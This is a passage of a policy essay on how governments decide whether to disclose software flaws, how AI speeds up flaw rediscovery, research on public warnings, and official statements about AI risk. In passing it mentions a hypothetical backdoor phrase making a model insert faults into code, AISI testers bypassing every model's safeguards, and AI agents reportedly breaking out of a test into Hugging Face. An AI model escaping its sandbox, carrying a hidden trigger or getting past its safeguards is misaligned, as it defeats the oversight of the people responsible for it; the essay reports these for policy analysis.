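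But Shor had proved which encryption a quantum computer could break, so cryptographers could design and attack replacements before anyone built the machine. No comparable proof supports forecasts that AI will escape human control. Researchers disagree about how it would happen, and no standards body can publish a tested substitute for the AI systems involved. A government could fund the search for one and invite outside researchers to attack the proposals, as NIST did. Until that search succeeds, it can warn people that the danger may be coming, but it cannot give them a tested replacement.

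## Deciding whether to reveal software flaws

Security agencies often have to decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for their own hacking, so they have a written procedure called the equities process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The process covers zero-days, which are flaws that the maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. The American version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

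The US government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the web. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed that officials had a formal process, which it said was biased towards disclosure. But Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that agencies ignored the process from 2010 to 2013. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cyber security, said that only the NSA reviewed flaws in those years, and that it did so internally.

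### The 2017 charter

The White House published the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to growing concern that the government was hoarding flaws and had lost control of some of its hacking tools. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. Some members care more about securing software than about breaking into it, but software companies and their customers have no seat.

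An agency that finds a new flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five to reply. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a consensus. The board meets monthly to decide the remaining cases, by vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. If the flaw is to be disclosed, the agency that found it aims to tell the company that makes the software within seven business days. If it is kept secret, the board reconsiders after a year, or sooner if someone else starts using the flaw.

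The charter lists its defensive criteria first. Officials ask how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to discover the flaw or otherwise learn of it, and whether the company would produce a patch and users would install it. They then consider how much the flaw helps spies, soldiers or police, and whether those agencies could get the same results another way. They also weigh the damage to relations with industry and other countries if people learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter gives these factors no weights. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws, because it cannot tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain the faulty code.

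The board can also take a middle course by telling only selected organisations about the flaw, issuing protective advice without describing it, or limiting how agencies use it.

Agencies do not have to submit a flaw they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms, though they must report it to the board's chair. As Zero Day explains, sellers ask for such an agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws other attackers are most likely to have. The charter also excludes badly configured products and the misuse of a product's ordinary features.

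Since December 2019 the law has required a yearly classified report to the congressional intelligence committees. According to the version of the statute on congress.wiki, the report must say how many flaws were reviewed and how many were disclosed. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number known to have patches. The rest of the process is policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress, but the intelligence committees must receive a report on the change.

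### The British process

On 29 November 2018, GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws (GCHQ, 2018). Technical experts from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence make the first assessment, and harder cases go to an Equity Board. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the Board's chair usually comes from the NCSC, and the NCSC's chief executive runs the committee above the Board. Officials may keep a flaw secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit". ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* noted that they review each decision within twelve months.

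Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that British and American officials apply much the same principles, but that other parts of government are less involved in Britain. Neither country gives its health department a seat, although cyber attacks often hit hospitals.

In Britain, an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, supervises the process. He is a senior judge, and his staff watched an Equity Board meeting in 2019 and recommended changes to how the board made decisions. *The Equities Process*, published by his office, explains that this supervision began at the request of GCHQ's director and had no basis in statute. An inspector who can read the files is a better check than a published percentage, but the public still learns little about the decisions. In its 2018 announcement, GCHQ admitted that it did not disclose every flaw, but it gave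 no figures.

### How many flaws the agencies disclose

American officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. The NSA put its own figure at 91 per cent in 2015, and Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the charter, repeated the claim in 2017, according to OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. The figure excludes flaws exempt from review, and it counts a minor fault in an obscure program the same as a way into every Windows computer. It also does not show when officials disclosed the flaws. Reuters reported in 2015 that the NSA often used flaws for its own attacks before revealing them.

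ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the latest to become public, covers the year to September 2023. In it, the agencies reported disclosing 39 flaws to companies or the public. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had kept the other 10 secret in at least one earlier year. ODNI did not publish the number of flaws reviewed or kept secret, so outsiders cannot use the appendix to check the 90 per cent claim. ODNI said the number patched was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

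ODNI released the document only to Senator Ron Wyden, who published it. Zero Day found no public version of the appendices that the law required for earlier years. A Wyden aide complained that outsiders cannot tell how often the agencies that attack computers outvote those that defend them.

How many flaws the government keeps secret is even less certain. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) estimated from interviews and public statements that the government held dozens of secret flaws and added fewer than ten a year. That would be far fewer than many experts had supposed and would fit the 90 per cent claim, but the estimate depends largely on what officials chose to tell Healey.

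### How often others find the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how long the secret lasts. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines 207 working exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws) from a private group that had supplied governments. The flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years before somebody disclosed them or a software update removed them. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection.

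Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Google's Android phone software and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often separate people reported the same one. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year.

The two studies measured different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed any rival spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. The other team studied popular products whose makers often pay for reports of flaws, which attracts many people to the same code. The flaws an agency values most may be harder to find than those. The true rediscovery rate for an agency's flaws probably varies by product, and neither study could observe discoveries by hostile governments, which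 matter most.

The difference matters more the longer officials wait to disclose a flaw. If others have a constant yearly chance *r* of finding it, the chance that they find it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. Over five years, RAND's rate gives about 25 per cent, while the higher estimates give between 56 and 67 per cent.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It could take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. Former employees told the newspaper that the tool had produced extraordinary intelligence.

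In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The first tools exploited flaws in security equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, and Healey concluded that the NSA almost certainly should have told those companies about the flaws. In January 2017 the group advertised a set of Windows tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the Windows exploit EternalBlue on 14 April.

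On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, halted the attack the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread. In June, Russian military hackers also used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an even more expensive attack.

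Users had eight weeks to install the patch before WannaCry, and many had not. Some would probably have been just as slow if the NSA had warned Microsoft years earlier, but far fewer vulnerable computers would have remained by the time the tool leaked. Outsiders cannot weigh that benefit against five years of intelligence they have never seen. The case does show that estimates of how often others rediscover flaws understate the risk of secrecy, because nobody had to find this flaw a second time. An agency that keeps a flaw secret also has to account for the chance that someone will steal it.

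The NSA handled another Windows flaw differently in January 2020. Windows 10 did not properly check some digital certificates, which computers use to confirm who made a program or runs a website. An attacker could have passed off malicious software as Microsoft's own, an ability a spy agency would value. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw and, for the first time, let the company publicly credit the agency with finding one.

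Microsoft released a patch on 14 January. The NSA published its own warning that day, and CISA gave civilian federal agencies ten business days to install the patch. The urgency was justified, since researchers demonstrated working attacks within about a day. Because researchers could confirm that the flaw was real, the NSA's warning was easier to trust than its 2015 announcement about quantum computing. But the NSA chose which flaw to disclose, so its good decision in this case is poor evidence about how it handles the flaws it has kept secret.

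### Why AI makes secrecy riskier

Two people who use the same AI model to search a program for flaws are much more likely to find the same ones than two experts who examine it themselves. A model can also search more code than any expert could read, and thousands of customers can run that search at once. Many people, including criminals, may therefore be able to find a flaw that only a few skilled teams could once have found.

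Companies that look for flaws say this is already happening. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improved (quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. One reason the team gave for changing its rules was the greater risk that several parties will find the same flaw, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026).

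Neither Google nor Anthropic published a rate that can be compared with the 2017 studies. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says its reward scheme received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but it doesn't give the total number of reports, so the increase could partly reflect researchers submitting more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public register of AI-discovered flaws are duplicates. That is more than a fifth, but some may be repeated reports from Anthropic's own project.

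Lawfare described how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and downloadable models to find flaws that Anthropic's more advanced Mythos model had discovered. Repeating a discovery is easier than making it first, but his result suggests that an agency could not rely on having the best model to keep its discoveries private. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Google said that criminals had used a model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a weapon. Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. It was the only confirmed case of its kind at the time.

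If AI raised the monthly chance of rediscovery to the level of RAND's yearly one, others would find about half of all secret flaws before the board's first annual review. Private researchers have already shortened their deadlines. Project Zero now publishes every flaw 90 days after telling the maker, even if no patch exists, and plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduced the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. An agency that waits a year to reconsider a secret assumes that others will take far longer to find the flaw than these researchers assume.

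AI also makes disclosure more dangerous for people who are slow to update. An attacker can use a model to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. Attackers exploited one AI-discovered flaw within four days of its publication, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Website operators had to rush to patch two PHP flaws that October. Companies may also receive more reports than they can handle. By November, Anthropic's register listed only 217 flaws as fixed. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, responded to Project Zero's new deadlines by warning that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

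These problems weaken the case for sending companies hundreds of unsorted reports, but they give agencies little reason to keep a dangerous flaw secret. The government can rank its findings and include a proposed patch with each. An agency that can use AI to find new flaws also loses less by disclosing one.

Officials do not appear to have published a revised charter. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the number of AI-discovered flaws demands changes to the process for deciding whether to keep them secret, and the Senate's 2026 intelligence bill would have the NSA review that process. The White House has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and coordinates repairs. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes company participation as voluntary. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism,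 major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle helps distribute reports that officials want companies to have, so the equities board still decides whether to disclose secret flaws.

### Adapting the process to AI models

An institute that tests AI models could borrow much of this procedure. The institute would set a deadline for each finding, have agencies with opposing interests argue their cases, and set a date for reviewing each finding kept secret. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, already has a seat on the American board.

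For AI, however, the charter's definition of a flaw would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as faults. A model that helps a customer break into a hospital network may be working as a capable programming assistant should, so officials could treat the attack as misuse of an ordinary feature. The exemption for non-disclosure agreements would also exclude many findings about unreleased models, because developers can make confidentiality a condition of access. Officials should refuse agreements that keep serious findings from the board.

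Patching is harder to apply to AI models. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can block a kind of request or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every customer at once. This can be faster than repairing ordinary software, though users may find another wording that gets past the block. Once a model has been downloaded, nobody can recall it. GCHQ's process offers little help with these models because it excludes software that the maker no longer supports, on the grounds that nobody would patch it.

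Faulty computer chips are a closer comparison. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers revealed in 2018, were weaknesses in the design of processors that companies had already sold. Companies could reduce the danger with software changes but could not redesign the chips in people's computers. Project Zero allowed extra time for these flaws (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reserves such exceptions for cases where delay would help prevent widespread harm. The team has granted five in twelve years and records them publicly.

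Officials could apply the same test to a model that people have already downloaded, delaying publication of a dangerous ability only while hospitals or other likely victims prepare. If nobody would use the time to prepare, delay helps only if attackers fail to discover the ability themselves, which becomes less likely as more people use the model.

Governments would usually be less tempted to keep an AI finding secret than a software flaw, because AISI and CAISI do not carry out attacks. An intelligence agency might still want to keep some findings secret, such as a hidden phrase that made a foreign company's model insert faults into customers' programs. It would have almost the same reasons for secrecy as the NSA had with EternalBlue. The board should treat that finding like any other zero-day and ask how many of its own country's hospitals and banks use the model.

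The equities process was also built to inform companies, and all 39 disclosures in the 2023 figures could have been private. An AI version would need a separate decision about when to tell the public. Project Zero's fixed dates are a useful model because publication goes ahead unless someone justifies a delay. The institute should also publish how many findings it considered, how many it withheld and for how long, and how many the developers fixed. It would need to track fixes from the start.

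## What studies of public warnings found

Officials who keep a danger secret often argue that people would panic, or would ignore later warnings if the first proved wrong. Researchers have tested these claims for decades, mostly by studying fires, storms and terrorism alerts. They have studied warnings about AI much less.

### Panic

In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined panic as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without thinking and without caring about others. Frightened people who walk out of a burning building together are not panicking by this definition. Quarantelli drew on interviews with disaster survivors and found that panic was rare. It was most likely when people thought they were about to be trapped, felt powerless and had nobody to rely on.

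The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' accounts of a nightclub fire that killed 165 people in Kentucky in 1977. He found that most guests had left in an orderly way and helped one another. The exceptions came late, when smoke had nearly closed the exits. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reached the same general conclusion from half a century of disaster research. This evidence comes from case studies, so it does not show how often people panic, and researchers could interview only survivors.

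Disaster research also cannot predict bank runs, which news of a flaw in payment software might cause. Customers who join a run may be acting sensibly, and so not panicking in Quarantelli's sense. In *Understanding Bank Runs* (2012), the economists Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri examined the records of a sound Indian bank whose depositors began to withdraw their money in 2001 after another bank failed. Depositors were more likely to withdraw if people they knew had done so. Those with a long history at the bank were more likely to stay, and deposit insurance only partly prevented withdrawals.

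When people cannot see a danger, they may also take more precautions than officials advise. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Researchers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveyed about 1,500 households by telephone and estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles had left. Many said confusing information was one of their reasons. If officials warned of an AI threat to hospitals without naming the vulnerable ones, patients could similarly stay away from safe ones.

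### False alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between storms and places, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

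Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports a different result, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents knew little about the true ratio and overestimated the warnings' accuracy. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

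Neither result is conclusive. Survey respondents do not always remember or admit what they did during a warning. Records of deaths avoid that problem, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways Simmons and Sutter could not measure, such as how well homes withstand wind.

An experiment avoids that problem, because the researchers decide who gets the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of simulated nights, given a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a much larger penalty if the roads froze. The experiment had 354 participants, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). False alarms had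 a moderate effect on whether participants followed the advice, but making false alarms slightly rarer did not help significantly. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

False alarms therefore probably do some harm, which the earlier warning calculation left out, but people don't stop listening after one or two. An agency can also go too far in reducing false alarms. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning" without becoming more skilful. They were raising fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover. He still saw merit in the change, because deaths are more likely where false alarms are common. An AI institute that waited until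 it was nearly certain before issuing a warning would face the same trade-off, and the public would be less likely to learn of a missed AI threat than of a missed tornado.

### Admitting uncertainty

An agency might also fear that people will trust it less if it admits how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

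In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the single figure and 4.31 with the range, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 with the sentence.

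The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments. Each entry is the difference from stating a single figure, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What people reported | Uncertainty as a numerical range | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
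| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A numerical range probably reduces trust less than a statement that the figure could be "higher or lower", because the range shows readers how wrong the figure might be. The result held in an experiment about migration to Britain, a divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less from the start, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. When an article on the BBC website gave a range for the unemployment rate, readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Calling a figure "estimated" had little effect because most readers did not take the word as a sign of uncertainty.

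These findings support publishing numbers with AI test results. In the earlier example of two successes in fifty attempts, the institute can report the 4 per cent success rate with a range of roughly 1 to 13 per cent. Intelligence agencies usually express doubt in words, but British analysts already use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent. They can print those figures beside the phrase whenever they warn the public.

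The studies are less helpful for forecasts that experts dispute. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) ran an international experiment on Covid-19 figures with 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source, and a further experiment found much the same for predictions. But a 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice of experiments on scientific uncertainty found that news of disagreement among experts tended to reduce belief and trust, while error ranges and probabilities did not. *Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes from the 2020 experiments that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair summary for an unemployment figure, but for a forecast that AI will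 escape human control, a range could mislead people by hiding experts' disagreement about how to estimate the risk at all.

### What makes people act

Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990). They found that before people act on a warning, they have to hear it, understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them, and they usually check it with neighbours or another source. A good message therefore identifies the danger, place, time and source, and gives people exact instructions. Mileti and Sorensen also found that no single source is credible to everyone, so a warning works better when several kinds of source issue it together. For an AI threat to hospitals, AISI could issue a joint message with the NCSC and the doctors' professional bodies.

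Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012) explains why people who believe a warning may still do nothing. People judge the precaution as well as the threat, asking whether it will work, what it costs and whether they know how to do it. They also look at what others are doing. Lindell and two colleagues later combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of responses to hypothetical ones. Official warnings and the sight of other people leaving consistently predicted who evacuated, while age, sex and income were weak predictors.

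The same pattern seems to hold for terrorism. In 2012 Michele Wood, Mileti and others published a survey of about 3,300 American households on how they had prepared for terrorism and other disasters. Households did more to prepare if they had received information about specific precautions or had seen others take them, so the researchers advised officials to talk less about the risk and more about what to do. The survey can't fully show which came first, because people who are already preparing may be more likely to notice such information.

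*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 papers on messages meant to arouse fear, with 27,372 participants. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they told people how able they were to protect themselves, and when they asked for a single action rather than a habit. A request to install one update is therefore more promising than advice to stay alert to AI-enabled fraud.

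### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for terrorism risk, from green for low to red for severe. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) reports that the level never fell below yellow in the first five years and rose to orange eight times. The alerts were often too vague to use. One in May 2003 listed possible targets including nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges and banks, and suggested that businesses consider caller identification for their phones.

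In a March 2003 poll, 73 per cent of Americans could name the current colour. Polls around that time found that 57 per cent thought the system provided useful information, but only 9 per cent had changed their routines because of it. Local officials gradually stopped responding too. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier compared the colours with the military's scale of readiness, where each level requires specific actions. The public had no such instructions, and he thought the alerts left people to worry.

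Shapiro and Cohen blamed the failure on distrust. The government had never said what evidence would justify each alert level, so people could not tell whether a change was honest. In February 2003, officials lowered the level from orange to yellow so that they could return it to orange, rather than raise it to red, when the Iraq war began. One of them said red "could create a real panic". By August 2004, about 40 per cent of Americans thought politics at least partly explained the increases.

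Voters who suspected that terrorism warnings were timed for political gain had some evidence. Robb Willer, then a graduate student at Cornell University, compared newspaper reports of official warnings from February 2001 to May 2004 with Gallup polls. President George W. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). Approval of how he handled the economy also rose, although the warnings had nothing to do with it. This does not prove that anyone timed the warnings for political gain, because real threats could have produced the same pattern.

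*The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (Davis and Silver, 2004) did not find the same benefit. It used two national surveys, of 1,448 and 1,963 people, and eleven Michigan surveys, most of about 1,000. Orange alerts generally made people more concerned about another attack but had no effect on Bush's approval. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, people who worried more about terrorism were more likely to approve of him, but by spring 2004 they were less likely to.

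*The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates* (Willer and Adams, 2008) reports a later experiment with 1,282 Americans, about half of whom read an article in which officials warned of an attack on the scale of those in September 2001. The article made them more concerned about security but did not change which candidate they preferred overall. Among political moderates, it reduced support for John McCain, whose policy on terrorism was close to Bush's. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes more recent experiments on terrorist threats, which suggested that people shift towards conservative views when a threat makes them angry rather than afraid.

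A government therefore cannot count on gaining support by exaggerating a threat, but people may still suspect it of trying. Publishing the criteria for issuing a warning would help reduce that suspicion, as would giving the decision to someone who does not answer to a politician facing re-election.

A task force reviewed the colour-coded alert system in 2009. CBS News reported that members of the public who wrote to the task force compared the system to the boy who cried wolf. The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that any system had to win back public confidence. According to extracts published by Security Debrief, it recommended naming the region and industry in danger, telling people what to do and explaining afterwards what had happened to the threat. It also wanted each alert to lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It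 thought the colours had worked reasonably well for police forces, companies and other institutions, which used them to plan, but poorly for the public.

The government replaced the colour-coded alerts in April 2011 with a system meant to give specific details and an end date. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that the new system had issued no alerts in its first four years. Officials had stopped issuing vague alerts but had not replaced them with specific ones. In December 2015 they added a more general bulletin for threats that did not justify a formal alert.

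### Trust in official statements about AI

Recent surveys about AI have mainly measured public trust in governments to regulate it. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a 25-country survey that Pew published that October, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to do so, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

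These answers do not show whether people would believe an official warning. Someone who distrusts the government's regulation because she thinks the government is too friendly to AI companies might take its warning especially seriously for that reason. She would probably give less weight to an official statement that a model was safe. A survey would have to ask about warnings and reassurances separately to measure trust in each.

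The most relevant experiments tested news headlines. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some evidence against the objection that warnings about distant dangers distract people from nearer ones. But the headlines did not come from a security agency, and the experiments measured people's opinions, not whether they took precautions.

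As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning from a government, a company and an independent scientist. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and AISI could do it before the next serious finding.

### From storms to AI

Shapiro and Cohen pointed out two differences between terrorism warnings and weather forecasts. Terrorists, unlike storms, may change their plans in response to a warning. People can also see whether a storm arrives, whereas a successful terrorism warning may result in no attack. Both differences apply to warnings about criminals who use AI, so records of attempted break-ins and repaired flaws would matter as much as records did for the year 2000 problem.

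Residents of a tornado area receive many warnings and know where to shelter. An AI warning may be the first of its kind, so the effect of repeated false alarms matters less at the start, and clear instructions matter more. The findings on message content probably apply best to AI warnings, because people facing any danger need to know whether it concerns them and what they can do. The false alarm figures apply least well, because sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, while a hospital that disconnects its records may lose days of work, and its managers are likely to be less forgiving of a false alarm.

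Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, is closer to a slow-building AI threat because it has no smell and can cause lung cancer after many years. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Neil Weinstein and colleagues showed different videos to nearly 1,900 homeowners in Ohio. Among those who had already decided to test, about 8 per cent ordered a test kit after an unrelated video and about 10 per cent after one that stressed the risk. When the researchers instead explained how to test and supplied an order form, about a third ordered one. For homeowners who had not yet decided, information about the risk and an easy way to test worked best together.

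An AI warning could use the same approach if there is something to order or install. A hospital, for example, could receive a program that checks its network for the weakness and instructions for fixing it. AISI's warning about losing control of AI has no equivalent of a test kit. The radon and fear studies suggest that such a warning will worry some people more without changing much of what they do at home. The studies do not show whether those people would vote differently or write to their member of Parliament, which may be the most useful things they can do about this risk.

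## What agencies have told the public about AI capabilities

On 26 October 2023, less than a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that he was publishing his government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He called this a highly unusual step. British and American officials have since told the public about AI through forecasts, test results, speeches and letters. Some of these communications included evidence and advice on what to do, but many included neither.

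### British forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In their 2023 paper, the intelligence agencies expected that in the period to 2025 generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, would worsen existing dangers more often than it created new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They thought online harms such as fraud and cyber attacks were the most likely. A longer paper from the Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030. It concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat if people failed to control advanced AI, though many experts considered this very unlikely. Sunak told the public that they should not lose sleep over this risk.

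The agencies published their conclusions but not the intelligence behind them, and nobody asked readers to take precautions. The papers were mainly background for the governments and companies at the summit. They also gave voters an official account of the risks before Parliament had considered any law on frontier AI.

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Pat McFadden, a senior minister, told a conference that he was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The report describes its sources more broadly, as a combination of classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public material. Readers cannot tell which judgements depend on classified intelligence, so they can infer little about the strength of the evidence from the fact that the assessment was declassified.

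The NCSC told readers how confident it was, using terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95 per cent) make parts of a cyber attack more effective, and that the most important development was "highly likely" (80 to 90 per cent) to be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" (25 to 35 per cent) by 2027, and expected that skilled attackers would still have to take part.

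The prediction about software flaws has proved accurate so far, as researchers used AI in 2026 to find serious weaknesses in some of the world's most widely used programs. The prediction about automation looks less accurate, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026. This does not prove the analysts wrong, since the break-in was not an attack by a hostile group and events with a 30 per cent chance often happen. But a company that took "unlikely" to mean "not before 2028" would have been badly prepared. The analysts had also warned that technical surprises were likely.

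The assessment advised everyone from sole traders to public bodies to keep their systems up to date and follow the NCSC's guidance on using AI securely. This was sensible advice, but most of it would have been the same without AI.

Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, raised the more speculative danger of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control in his annual speech on 16 October 2025. He said his staff were considering such future risks. AI might never "mean" people harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He gave no example, probability or advice, so the speech was of little use as a public warning. But it told members of Parliament that MI5 was working on the problem, so they could ask what it had found.

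### Test results and advice to businesses

AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than a tenth of the time in early 2024. Testers had found a way around the safeguards of every model they examined, though this was becoming harder. It took them about seven hours to get past one model's safeguards, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

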